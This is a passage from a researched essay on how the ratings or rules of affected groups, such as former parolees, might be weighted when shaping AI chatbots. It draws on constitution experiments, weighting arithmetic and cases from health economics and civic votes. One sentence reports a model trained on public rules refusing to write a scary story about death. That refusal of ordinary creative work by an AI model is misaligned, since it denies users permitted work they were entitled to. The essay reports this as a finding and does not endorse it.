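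The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, religion and age, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility partly explains the improvement on disability. If so, a rule about a minority's needs can change how a model treats that minority even when the general public votes on the rule. But they compared only one model of each kind, so they can't show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

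Popular rules could also have odd effects. The public wanted the "least scary" response, and the model trained on the public's rules refused to write a scary story about death. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's model responded that it had no view.

Anthropic used the same training questions to compare answers under both constitutions, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those questions. A rule about therapists and parole agents might likewise have little effect if no training question mentioned either, so whoever writes the rule would also need to help write the questions.

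### Community Models

An Anthropic policy memo, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, suggested tailoring the method to specific communities. CIP did this in Community Models, which describes three groups that took part: Sri Lankan journalists covering technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, the former prisoners who had warned about therapists employed by parole departments. Members proposed principles and voted on them in Polis, and group-aware consensus determined which ones passed. Former prisoners no longer had to persuade a thousand strangers. However, a cluster of members could still block a rule that most members wanted, and a few coordinated votes have more influence in a small community.

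CIP used an existing model without retraining it. The model checks each question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it. This is much easier for a community to set up than training one. Anthropic's team found training so complicated that they doubted they could have managed it without close help from the method's original developers.

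The Second Life Project's constitution tells the model to consider the trauma of imprisonment and the power of parole officers, and always to put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. None of the 75 principles from the national vote mentions prison or parole. Some could even favour the bad answer, since a model told to promote good mental health and be as law-abiding as possible might well send a man to his therapist and his parole agent. Anthropic's constitution did tell the model to suggest a lawyer, but as a way to avoid giving legal advice, and a man who asks about sleep and therapy doesn't seem to be asking for legal advice.

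The community's rule has a weakness too. A man who is about to miss a required appointment may need to tell his parole agent within the hour, and he may have no lawyer to call. A parole lawyer could help the community write an exception. CIP argues that outside experts were unlikely to have seen the need for the community's rule, but it offers no comparison with a panel of experts, and a parole lawyer might have thought of the rule.

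All three communities finished their constitutions, but CIP found that members often made little use of the resulting chatbots. CIP mainly blames its choice of product, because someone who wants a different answer from a personal chatbot can change the prompt. It also observed that people agreed on abstract values before working out what they needed, and that most people use AI alone, so a community's model seemed less useful to them than ChatGPT. CIP now recommends that communities write rules for systems their members can't control, such as a hospital's triage software or a court's case management tools. These explanations come from CIP's observations and conversations with the communities, and it has not tested them separately.

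The point about prompting applies poorly to parole, because people can't ask a chatbot to allow for a danger they have never heard of. The members who wrote the rule already knew to call a lawyer, so they had less need than most people for a chatbot that would tell them to. The people most likely to benefit are prisoners due for release who have never heard of the Second Life Project. Low use by the members who wrote the rule is therefore weak evidence against it, though it shows that CIP had no way of getting the rule to the people who needed it.

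A better test would add the rule to a chatbot that newly released people already use. Former parolees and parole lawyers could compare its answers with and without the rule. CIP recommends such side-by-side comparisons for future projects. It also suggests starting from questions that existing models get wrong instead of from abstract values. A red-teaming exercise could supply those questions.

### STELA

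In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already worked from examples. They recruited 44 people in the United States from four historically marginalised groups: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asians, 11 African Americans and 9 Latinos. Experts listed themes of hostile speech about each group, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. The researchers picked conversations that seemed neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. Participants rated them at home, discussed them in groups of four to six for 90 minutes, and rated them again. Each person received $150.

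In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a scholarship. It first said he was likely to qualify, then told him his five years in industry meant he was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and referred him to someone who could.

Two researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said. Nobody voted on the rules, and a rule went on the list even if only one of the researchers had drawn it from the discussions, so a single remark could be enough. The same idea would have needed support from at least 72% of each cluster to pass Anthropic and CIP's vote. A focus group is therefore much better than a vote at picking up a concern that few people know about, but it can't show how many people share it.

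Some of the rules were specific. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants said a chatbot shouldn't infer race from skin colour. The national vote mostly produced general principles, such as choosing the friendliest response.

Bergman and colleagues also compared the rules from their focus groups with those that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the entries from the focus groups, compared with 31% to 73% of those from each developer. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the focus groups' entries, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's.

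People recruited because of past mistreatment asked for fewer rules about harm. This may partly reflect how the rules were sorted, since a rule against prejudice could count as impartiality while a rule against harmful stereotypes counted as avoiding harm. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that marginalised people want a careful, impartial chatbot because others so often dismiss what they say. However, the representative sample in Anthropic and CIP's experiment also put more emphasis on impartiality than the developer did. The public in general may want more impartiality than developers do, and STELA had no comparison group to show whether marginalised people hold this preference more strongly.

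Participants also had limited control. *CALMA* (2025), a paper on another way to elicit values, points out that STELA's participants judged conversations that researchers had selected on themes set in advance. They didn't talk to the chatbot or write the rules. But the researchers did ask each community in its first session what the examples had missed, and they used the replies when choosing examples for the second session. A former parolee could have raised the problem with therapists then.

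Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules, and they leave open whether rules from communities reduce harm more than developers' rules do. They also warn that what a community wants may conflict with human rights or the law, and they think experts may need to correct it when it does.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), members of the public commented on the behaviour of models, and OpenAI used the comments to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mainly over political content, sexual or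 graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a reasoning model. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The public's comments could therefore affect a document that OpenAI uses for its products, whereas the 2023 experiment with Anthropic produced a separate research model. But OpenAI made the final decisions, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

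OpenAI sought a wide range of people rather than affected people, and focused on preferences that participants shared. An average of 80% agreement with the model's ranking can easily hide a small group's disagreement. If 2% of participants always disagreed and everyone else agreed 82% of the time, the average would still be about 80%.

The written explanations are more promising than the rankings for small groups. According to OpenAI, a researcher who read them inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. A warning about parole therapists might likewise appear in only two or three explanations, and would change the Model Spec only if someone noticed it and thought it worth checking. OpenAI concedes that this kind of reading gets harder with more participants.

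### Constitutions and proposals in 2026

Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on the 84-page constitution it published in January 2026. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) mentions two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official among them. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim its document is a constitution in the legal sense of "flowing from the governed". *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) criticises the document for never mentioning human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Affected communities might not have corrected this omission, since none of STELA's rules fell into the category of respecting rights.

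*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the 2023 experiment showed the public can write a constitution for an AI model, but that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles apply. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would select three constitutions every two years. Companies would have to train a model on one of those constitutions to qualify for federal contracts.

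Such a council would have more power than the participants in any of these experiments, but a small affected group could easily have no member on it. If one adult in 300 were on parole, a council of 100 would have a 72% chance of including no parolees. The council could invite parolees to give evidence, although Frazier would have AI experts from government and industry prepare its training materials. Members would choose between finished constitutions, so they could add a rule about parole only when amending a constitution the council had already adopted.

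*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for drafting a constitution from people's general statements about what they want from AI and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. People preferred this constitution to one from an earlier method that didn't use their reasons. The method could suit affected raters, whose reasons contain much more information than their choices.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revising the document as people test it. A rule that failed a national vote could then stay in the text as a contested provision. Later drafters would know from the label that former prisoners had asked for the rule, but in the meantime the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should say to a man on parole.

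## Setting the weight of affected raters

Suppose 100 people rate the chatbot's answer about therapy, and 10 of them have been on parole. Eight of the ten call the answer harmful, as do 27 of the other 90. With one vote each, 35% of the panel finds the answer harmful, and a developer who withdraws answers at 50% will keep it. If each former parolee's vote counts *w* times, the share becomes

(8*w* + 27) ÷ (10*w* + 90)

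With a weight of 6, this is 75 ÷ 150, or 50%, and the developer withdraws the answer. The former parolees are still a tenth of the panel, but they now hold 40% of the votes.

The extra weight makes the result less reliable. One former parolee who changes his mind now moves it by 4 percentage points, where he used to move it by 1. Statisticians describe this loss with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise result:

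(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

With equal weights, the effective sample size is 100² ÷ 100, or 100. If the 10 affected raters each have a weight of 6 and the other 90 have a weight of 1, it is 150² ÷ (10 × 36 + 90 × 1), or 22,500 ÷ 450, which is 50. The developer has paid 100 people for about as much precision as 50 equally weighted raters would provide.

The developer could avoid the loss by recruiting 40 former parolees and 60 others and giving everyone one vote, though finding the 30 additional former parolees would be difficult. If the two groups answered in the same proportions as before, 32 former parolees and 18 others would object. The result would again be 50%, but with an effective sample size of 100. The developer could also use this panel to estimate what the original mix of people would think. Counting each former parolee as a quarter of a vote and everyone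 else as one and a half votes brings the share who object back to 35%, with an effective sample size of 73.

### Choosing among the options

A developer can give affected raters more influence in several ways, and the best choice depends on the reason for doing so.

| Option | In the example | Reason it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Over-recruitment, with equal votes | 40 former parolees and 60 others | Knowledge |
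| Fixed multiplier | Six votes for each former parolee | Knowledge, if accuracy sets the number; entitlement, if stakes set it |
| Reserved seats | Four of the 12 places on every panel | Entitlement |
| Veto | The answer goes if most former parolees object | Entitlement |
| Separate reporting | "80% of former parolees and 30% of others object" | Knowledge |

When affected raters are recruited for what they know, over-recruiting them works better than multiplying the weight of their ratings, because new people bring new experiences. Multiplying ten people's ratings by six only counts the same opinions six times, and it also gives six votes to any impostor who got through the screener.

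Reserved seats guarantee that affected people are present even if recruitment goes badly, but the other raters may not listen to them. If 12 people rate the answer without discussing it and four are former parolees, about 47% of the panel will object on average, which isn't enough to withdraw the answer. Reserved seats have more effect when the panel talks before voting, because the four can tell the other eight who employs the therapist.

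A veto is the strongest protection, and its effect depends on who holds it. Farzulla's strict principle of consent would give one to every affected person. Suppose each of the ten former parolees has a 5% chance of objecting to a good answer, perhaps because he misread it, and that these mistakes are independent. Together they would block about 40% of good answers. If the veto belonged to the group and required six objections, such mistakes would almost never block a good answer. The developer also has to decide what happens after a veto, because the chatbot must still respond to the man who asked. If the old answer stays in place until everyone accepts a new one, a veto could preserve the advice that the former parolees dislike most.

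Separate reporting doesn't require anyone to choose a weight. It suits a developer who treats affected raters' objections as warnings to investigate, but it gives those raters no power over the decision, so it does little for people entitled to a say. It also still requires recruiting enough affected raters for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the former parolees' 80% runs from about 49% to 94% with ten raters, and would narrow to about 65% to 90% with 40.

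### Where a multiplier could come from

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* lists the subjective choice of weights among the problems with voting. Under the knowledge reason, however, a developer can sometimes calculate them. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the most accurate way to combine votes on a question with two equally likely answers. If voters make their mistakes independently, and each is right with probability *p*, each vote should have a weight proportional to

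ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Suppose former parolees are right 80% of the time about whether a clinic passes on what its patients say, and other raters are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 1.39 and 0.41, so a former parolee should count about 3.4 times as much as another rater. To count six times as much, a former parolee would have to be right about 92% of the time. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

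The calculation needs questions with known answers, and it overstates the value of people who make the same mistakes. If all ten former parolees heard about the clinic from the same man, their answers are closer to one independent report than to ten.

Under the entitlement reason, weights would depend on what each person has at stake, so raters who risk prison would get much larger weights than raters who risk slightly worse advice about sleep. If each former parolee has a weight of 100, 76% of the weighted panel objects, close to the former parolees' own figure of 80%. The effective sample size falls to 12, and the other 90 raters have so little influence that the developer might as well have asked only the former parolees.

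*The Last Vote*, a 2025 proposal for governing language models, tries to accommodate both reasons. It lists seven groups, including affected communities, technical experts and industry, each of which proposes how to prioritise risks. Each group's score includes a term for its expertise and a term for the impact on it. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares of influence by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If all seven scores are equal, each group gets 14%. If the affected communities' score is one point higher than the others, they get 31%, and with a two-point lead they get 55%. Whoever decides how many points an impact is worth therefore largely decides how influence is divided, even though the formula looks neutral.

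Whatever the source of the weight, the developer should fix it before seeing the ratings. Otherwise, in the example, the developer could choose a weight of 5 to keep the answer or 7 to withdraw it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in language models that judge answers meant to satisfy several people with conflicting wishes. When a model gave each answer a single overall score, the weight it implicitly placed on each person was unstable, which could change scores considerably when some people were much more satisfied than others. The paper's remedy is to set the weights from the question alone, before the model sees any answers, and to estimate each person's satisfaction separately.

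A developer who can't justify a particular weight can publish the weight at which the decision would change. In the example, the decision changes only if a former parolee is given at least six times the weight of any other rater. Readers can then judge whether six is too high without agreeing on the right weight.

In preference training, weighting the ratings may not be enough to shape the finished model as intended. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a reward model can combine people's preferences in a desirable way without the trained model inheriting that property. A developer who gives former parolees extra weight should therefore check what the finished chatbot tells people on parole.

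### WeBuildAI

An early attempt to set such weights for a real service was made at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. It matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people involved in the service design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

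Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as distance, poverty and the time since their last donation. Software learned a model of the participant's priorities from these choices. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever of the two represented them better. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked the eligible recipients. The algorithm combined the rankings with the Borda rule, under which the last place earns no points and each higher place earns one more.

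Lee and colleagues asked participants whether everyone's ranking should count equally. All but one said influence should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the shares proposed for each group, then divided each group's share evenly among its members' models.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
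| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most weight because they run the service and know the whole system. Recipient organisations mattered because they have to accept the food, and volunteers because they meet both donors and recipients. Donors got the least weight, and most donors agreed with this, because their part ends when the food leaves the building. These reasons are mostly about knowledge and involvement, and they led to one staff member counting about five times as much as someone from a food pantry. By the formula above, the 23 models had an effective sample size of about 12.

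The people who ate the food had no vote and were represented by staff at the recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that, for privacy reasons, the organisation had no contact details for them. Under the entitlement reason, this is a serious gap, because a family that goes without dinner has more at stake than a volunteer with a longer drive. The researchers planned to include clients later and teach them a little about how the service works.

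The group that sets the shares can also favour itself. Staff were among the participants who proposed the shares, but 13 of the 15 people who answered ranked staff first, so staff votes alone don't explain the result. The average might have been different if clients had taken part. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a scheme in which residents decide how to spend public money, also has participants help to set the weights, and it sends each of them a receipt showing how their share of the budget was spent. A former parolee could use a similar receipt to check whether his extra votes had ever changed an answer.

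When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, it spread the food much more evenly than the staff had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same amount and 100 when one receives everything, fell from 68 to 42. The typical recipient was in a poorer area, and the median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But this was a simulation, and it compared the algorithm with staff working by hand, so it doesn't show whether the 46–24–19–11 split did better than equal votes would have. All the groups wanted short trips and help for needy areas, so other weights might have given similar results.

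Alongside the combined score, the finished tool also showed the staff member making the final decision how each group had ranked a recipient on average. One volunteer worried that the staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food, and hoped that seeing the difference would make them reconsider. A staff member said she might use the rankings to break a tie, which suggests that a separate report can have little influence when nobody has to act on it.

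Other proposals have since used WeBuildAI's voting method as a model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests it as one way to govern AI systems built from components contributed by different people, although the researchers ran their own systems centrally. The paper adds that developers could weight decisions by how much each person contributed. That would favor people with data and technical skill, and a parolee who had contributed nothing would have no influence over advice that could send him back to prison.

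### Jury learning

WeBuildAI's participants decided the shares together, but *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves them to the developer, who fills twelve jury seats by characteristics such as race, gender or politics. The system predicts how such a jury would rate a comment, so nobody has to convene one. It learns from existing ratings how each rater tends to judge, draws 100 juries that fit the developer's description, and predicts every juror's rating. It then averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

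Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier was least accurate. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

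To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed 16 of their juries. People who weren't White provided about a quarter of the ratings in the original data, but the moderators gave them about three quarters of the jury seats. To explain their choices, seven moderators cited a group's relevant experience or knowledge, six cited its history of marginalisation or harm, and four cited whether the sample comments had targeted it. These explanations include versions of both the knowledge reason and the entitlement reason, but a seat has the same effect whatever the moderator's reason for assigning it.

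The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters. These reversals don't show that the new decisions were better, and they may not all be due to the choice of jurors. Jury learning is a different and more accurate system, so it would probably have reversed some decisions even with jurors who matched the original raters. Comparing the moderators' juries with matched juries in the same system would isolate the effect of the choice of jurors.

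Two features of the system could be useful for affected raters. The first lets the allocation of jury seats depend on the subject, so that women get more seats when a comment concerns women. Former parolees could likewise get extra weight on questions about parole but not on questions about cooking. The second finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose former parolees would rate an answer 2.0 for harm, other people would rate it 0.6, and the system flags any answer that averages above 1. A jury of twelve with three former parolees gives an average of 0.95, and one with four gives 1.07, so giving one more seat to a former parolee reverses the verdict.

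The system can only seat people who are described in the data. It does not fill seats from groups with too few raters, and former parolees would probably be one of those groups in any general dataset. The seats in the moderators' study were also demographic, although the people who collected the comments had asked raters whether they had been personally targeted by toxic content. Seating people by that answer would reflect lived experience more closely than seating them by race.

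Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist model. They also worry that platforms could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They want developers to publish the make-up of each jury, and they compare the resulting debate to the procedure American lawyers use to challenge the exclusion of a juror.

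### Predicting when the targeted group disagrees

Fleisig and colleagues objected that a developer may not recognise whom a text targets, or may pick jurors who confirm the developer's existing views. They used the same toxicity ratings but did not have the developer pick a jury. One part of their system predicts which group a text could harm. Another uses raters' demographic details and survey answers to predict how members of that group would rate it. If the prediction conflicts with the majority's verdict, the system can flag the text as possibly mislabelled or send it to a human moderator. This is a form of separate reporting, since the targeted group's predicted view can prompt a review instead of being averaged with everyone else's.

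The predicted average for the targeted group was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a system that knew nothing about the raters. However, predictions for individual raters were off by 0.80 on texts that members of the group had found offensive, compared with 0.73 on all texts about them, so they were somewhat worse on the texts that matter most. In a check of 100 texts, the system identified exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of the right ones for 81. When it missed a group, the text most often targeted people because of their race. Fleisig and colleagues measured these errors separately, so their results don't show how many real conflicts the system would catch or how many of its flags would be false alarms.

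The system was about as accurate when it had only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem as when it had all the demographic details. It also predicts how much members of the targeted group will disagree with each other, so a developer can see when the group's average hides a division of opinion.

Fleisig and colleagues warn against using predictions in place of real members of a group. They suggest using the predictions to decide which texts to show to more people from that group. For example, if former parolees had rated 500 of a chatbot's answers, a similar system could pick out the few hundred of the next 50,000 answers that former parolees would be most likely to dispute. The developer could then spend its budget for affected raters on those answers. It should also include some answers chosen at random, because the system will probably miss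 dangers that didn't come up in the first 500.

### Patients and the public in health economics

Health agencies have faced a similar choice for decades. Many compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state as bad as being dead counts as 0. One way to value a state in between is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid it. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with a disability and eight in full health values a year with the disability at 0.8. Agencies can ask people who have the condition or members of the public who imagine having it.

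Reviews differ on how much it matters whether patients or the public give the ratings. Dolders and colleagues (2006) pooled the available comparisons and found no significant difference between the two groups. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients gave higher values. The difference may depend on whether patients judge their own present health or a written description of an illness, since a short description leaves out most of what a patient knows about living with it.

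Many disabled people report better lives than outsiders expect. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) called this the "disability paradox". They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested whether such reports match people's moods. They used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people at random moments how they felt. The patients' average mood was about as good as the healthy people's, although healthy people had imagined that dialysis would make them much less happy.

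People who argue for using patients' values point out that someone who imagines losing the use of their legs tends to think about the loss itself and forget that they would still have friends, work and television. Those who prefer the public's values reply that patients may have lowered their expectations, much as Elster and Sen feared. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) distinguish several kinds of adaptation. If a patient learns new skills and takes up new activities, his life has really improved, and there is no reason to discount what he says about it. But a patient who has forgotten what good health was like may underrate the benefit of a cure.

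Recovery can also change how people rate a condition they have lived with. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) found that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, valued life with one less highly than people who still had one. If something similar happens with parole, giving extra weight to "people with experience of parole" could produce different results depending on how many of them have finished it.

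Higher values don't always help patients. Suppose the public values a year with some condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. A treatment that keeps a patient alive for ten more years without curing the condition is worth 6 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. But curing someone who would live ten years anyway is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values and only 2 by the patients'. An agency that adopted patients' values would therefore have less reason to pay for cures.

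The other main argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the health service and might need any part of it one day, so they have a claim to decide what it should buy. Expert panels in the United States recommended the general public's values for standard analyses in 1996 and again in 2016. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has patients describe their own health on a questionnaire, then uses values from a sample of the UK public to determine what each description is worth. Sweden's drug-pricing agency has instead preferred values from people who have the condition.

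The public's values have also caused legal trouble. Oregon ranked treatments for its Medicaid programme, which pays for the health care of people on low incomes, and used a telephone survey to learn how residents rated symptoms and disabilities. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, partly because it thought the ranking relied on stereotypes about disabled people's lives. The state won approval the next year with a revised list.

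A compromise is to help the public imagine the condition better. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson asked people to think about how they had adapted to difficult experiences, and these people then predicted a better quality of life with a disability than they had predicted before. Asking people to think about the parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged did not have this effect. Anyone briefing crowdworkers about parole should therefore test the briefing, since even a sensible one may have no effect.

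NICE's division of labour would suit the parole answer fairly well. Former parolees would describe what happened to men who confided in their therapists, and a wider panel would decide what the chatbot should say. But the argument for giving the public the final say is weaker here, because most people never expect to be on parole, whereas anyone can fall ill. A health service also has one budget, so treating one patient leaves less money for others, but a chatbot can warn a man on parole about his therapist without changing its advice to anyone else. If the warning is wrong, the harm again falls mainly on men on parole, some of whom will avoid therapy that would have helped them.

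## Handling a group that disagrees with itself

The weights in the parole example worked because eight of the ten former parolees agreed with each other. Affected people are often more divided. Chance and colleagues measured this division in their study of reclaimed slurs, in which every rater belonged to a community that the slur targets.

### Raters and reclaimed slurs

The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts containing a slur for gay people, Black people or women, and chose 100 for each slur. Twenty-one people rated them, each working on a single slur. They judged whether the writer was using the word in a reclaimed way, whether the use was derogatory, and whom it was aimed at. They also judged whether a system should report the post as hate speech, once assuming the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the writer didn't.

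| Slur for | Raters | Alpha | Would report if the writer is a member | Would report if the writer is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 6 | 0.15 | 29% | 56% |
| Black people | 6 | 0.06 | 24% | 54% |
| Women | 9 | 0.21 | 41% | 56% |

The alphas are roughly averages over the seven questions on the form, and no question had an alpha above 0.33. Raters agreed most about whether a use was derogatory and much less about whether it was reclaimed.

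The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts of answers, show a more consistent pattern. Raters rarely agreed on a particular post, but for every slur they wanted the system to be more lenient with members of the group than with outsiders. A developer who saw only the alphas would miss this shared view. The form may have encouraged this view, though, because asking the same question twice with one detail changed suggests that the detail should matter.

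Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One rater took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Raters of posts containing the slur for women left about 12% of the required answers blank. In some posts the word meant an actual dog, and one rater didn't feel entitled to judge posts that also insulted other groups.

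Interviews with seven of the raters revealed differences that more context wouldn't remove. A trans interviewee, whom the researchers had counted as a member of the group, thought the anti-gay slur belonged to the cisgender gay men who had reclaimed it. Both people interviewed about the slur for women had grown up hearing it used with contempt and encountered its reclaimed use later, through college and social media. Both people interviewed about the anti-Black slur said their own limits had shifted as their communities changed, so they might have rated the same posts differently a few years earlier.

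The samples are tiny, and all the raters came through networks for AI researchers. The paper also reports its numbers inconsistently, with one paragraph giving nine raters for the anti-gay slur and six for the slur for women. No outsiders rated the posts, so the study can't show that members disagree more than other people would. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group isn't enough to produce a reliable answer key. A small sample can support that conclusion, because strong disagreement among a few members shows that the answers depend on which members are chosen. It can't show how divided the wider communities are.

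### Extra weight in a divided group

In the parole example, a weight of 6 was enough to withdraw the chatbot's answer. If only six of the ten former parolees call the answer harmful, and 27 of the other 90 raters still do, the share who object is

(6*w* + 27) ÷ (10*w* + 90)

The weighted share of the panel that objects reaches 50% only when *w* is 18. The effective sample size then falls to about 22, and the former parolees hold two thirds of the votes. If one of the six former parolees who object changes his mind, the share drops by almost 7 percentage points. No weight can bring it back to 50%, because the former parolees are then split five to five and extra weight adds the same amount to both sides. Even at a weight of 100, only 48% of the weighted panel objects.

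A weight can therefore only enlarge a majority that the group already has. If *a* of the ten object, the weight needed is 18 ÷ (*a* − 5), so it rises from 6 to 9 to 18 as the number of objectors falls from eight to seven to six. The developer has to give former parolees the most weight when their majority is smallest. Ten raters also give little evidence of what most former parolees think. If six of them object, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all former parolees who would object runs from about 31% to 83%.

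Before choosing a weight, the developer should find out why the ten disagree. Perhaps the six saw therapists employed by the parole department and the four found their own. If so, they are judging different situations, and the chatbot could ask who employs the therapist before giving advice.

### Women who opposed votes for women

In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in town and city elections. Women who registered could take part because they could already vote for school committees. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes how women from wealthy Boston families organised against the proposal. They urged other women to stay away from the polls and declared in advance that silence would mean "opposition or indifference".

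The proposal lost, with 37% in favour (Ballotpedia, *1895 ballot measures*). According to Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016), over 96% of the women who voted supported it, but very few women voted, and both sides claimed to have won. Women who opposed women's suffrage had to register to vote before they could vote against it, and in the town of Concord some did.

A scheme that counted only the women who answered would have recorded near unanimity. But if 5% of eligible women had voted and 96% of them had said yes, support among all eligible women could have been anywhere from 4.8% to 99.8%. Other ways of counting gave other answers. In Britain, opponents of women's suffrage had collected 320,000 signatures by June 1910, according to Women Who Meant Business' *Women against the vote* (2022), but they had about 15,000 paying members, while the three main suffrage groups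 had about 60,000. The opponents claimed to speak for most women, but polls of random samples, which could have tested the claim, came decades later.

The division also followed differences in what women stood to gain. The Boston leaders were married to legislators, professors and businessmen, and could already influence politics through their husbands. The New York Public Library says that upper-class opponents of both sexes feared that immigrant and African American voters would dilute their power. Some Black women opposed the campaign because they expected that any new right to vote would exclude them in practice. A scheme that recorded only "women, opposed" would have grouped them with the upper-class women.

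Even an accurate count of women's opinions might not have settled the question. If the law changed, women who didn't want to vote could stay at home, but those who wanted to vote couldn't do so while it excluded them. Under the entitlement reason, it is hard to see why women who didn't want a say should be able to give it up on behalf of those who did. Opponents replied that votes for women would upset the division of labour that families depended on, and so change the lives even of women who never voted. The same argument could arise over a warning about parole therapists. A man who trusts his therapist can ignore the warning, but it could still harm him if it made other men drop out and his clinic closed.

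### Deaf people and cochlear implants

A cochlear implant is a surgically implanted device that stimulates the auditory nerve. When the FDA approved one for children in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf called the decision scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word, see themselves as a minority with its own language and don't think they need repair. They objected to operations on healthy children who couldn't consent, and feared the children would grow up without sign language.

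Other deaf people wanted the device, especially adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. In 2000 the association published a more neutral statement that accepted implants as one option among several. The documentary *Sound and Fury*, released the same year, followed a family that disagreed about implants. Heather's deaf parents decided against an implant for her, while her hearing uncle and aunt chose one for their deaf baby. Heather received an implant a few years later.

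The result of a rating scheme in 1991 would have depended on where its organizers recruited raters. Recruiting through the association would have produced strong opposition. Raters recruited through implant clinics would have been mainly adults who had chosen the operation and hearing parents, since more than nine in ten deaf children are born to hearing parents. Adults who had grown up with an implant could have best described how the operation affects a childhood, but hardly any existed yet, so neither route could have reached many of them.

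The people with the most at stake were small children, and waiting until they could answer would have affected the outcome, because children who get an implant early generally learn spoken language better than those who get one late. Somebody had to decide for them. Deaf adults knew what it was like to grow up deaf, while hearing parents were responsible for the child but had usually never known a deaf person. The association's change of position is also a reason why the developer should date a panel's verdict and ask again.

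### Who gets into the room

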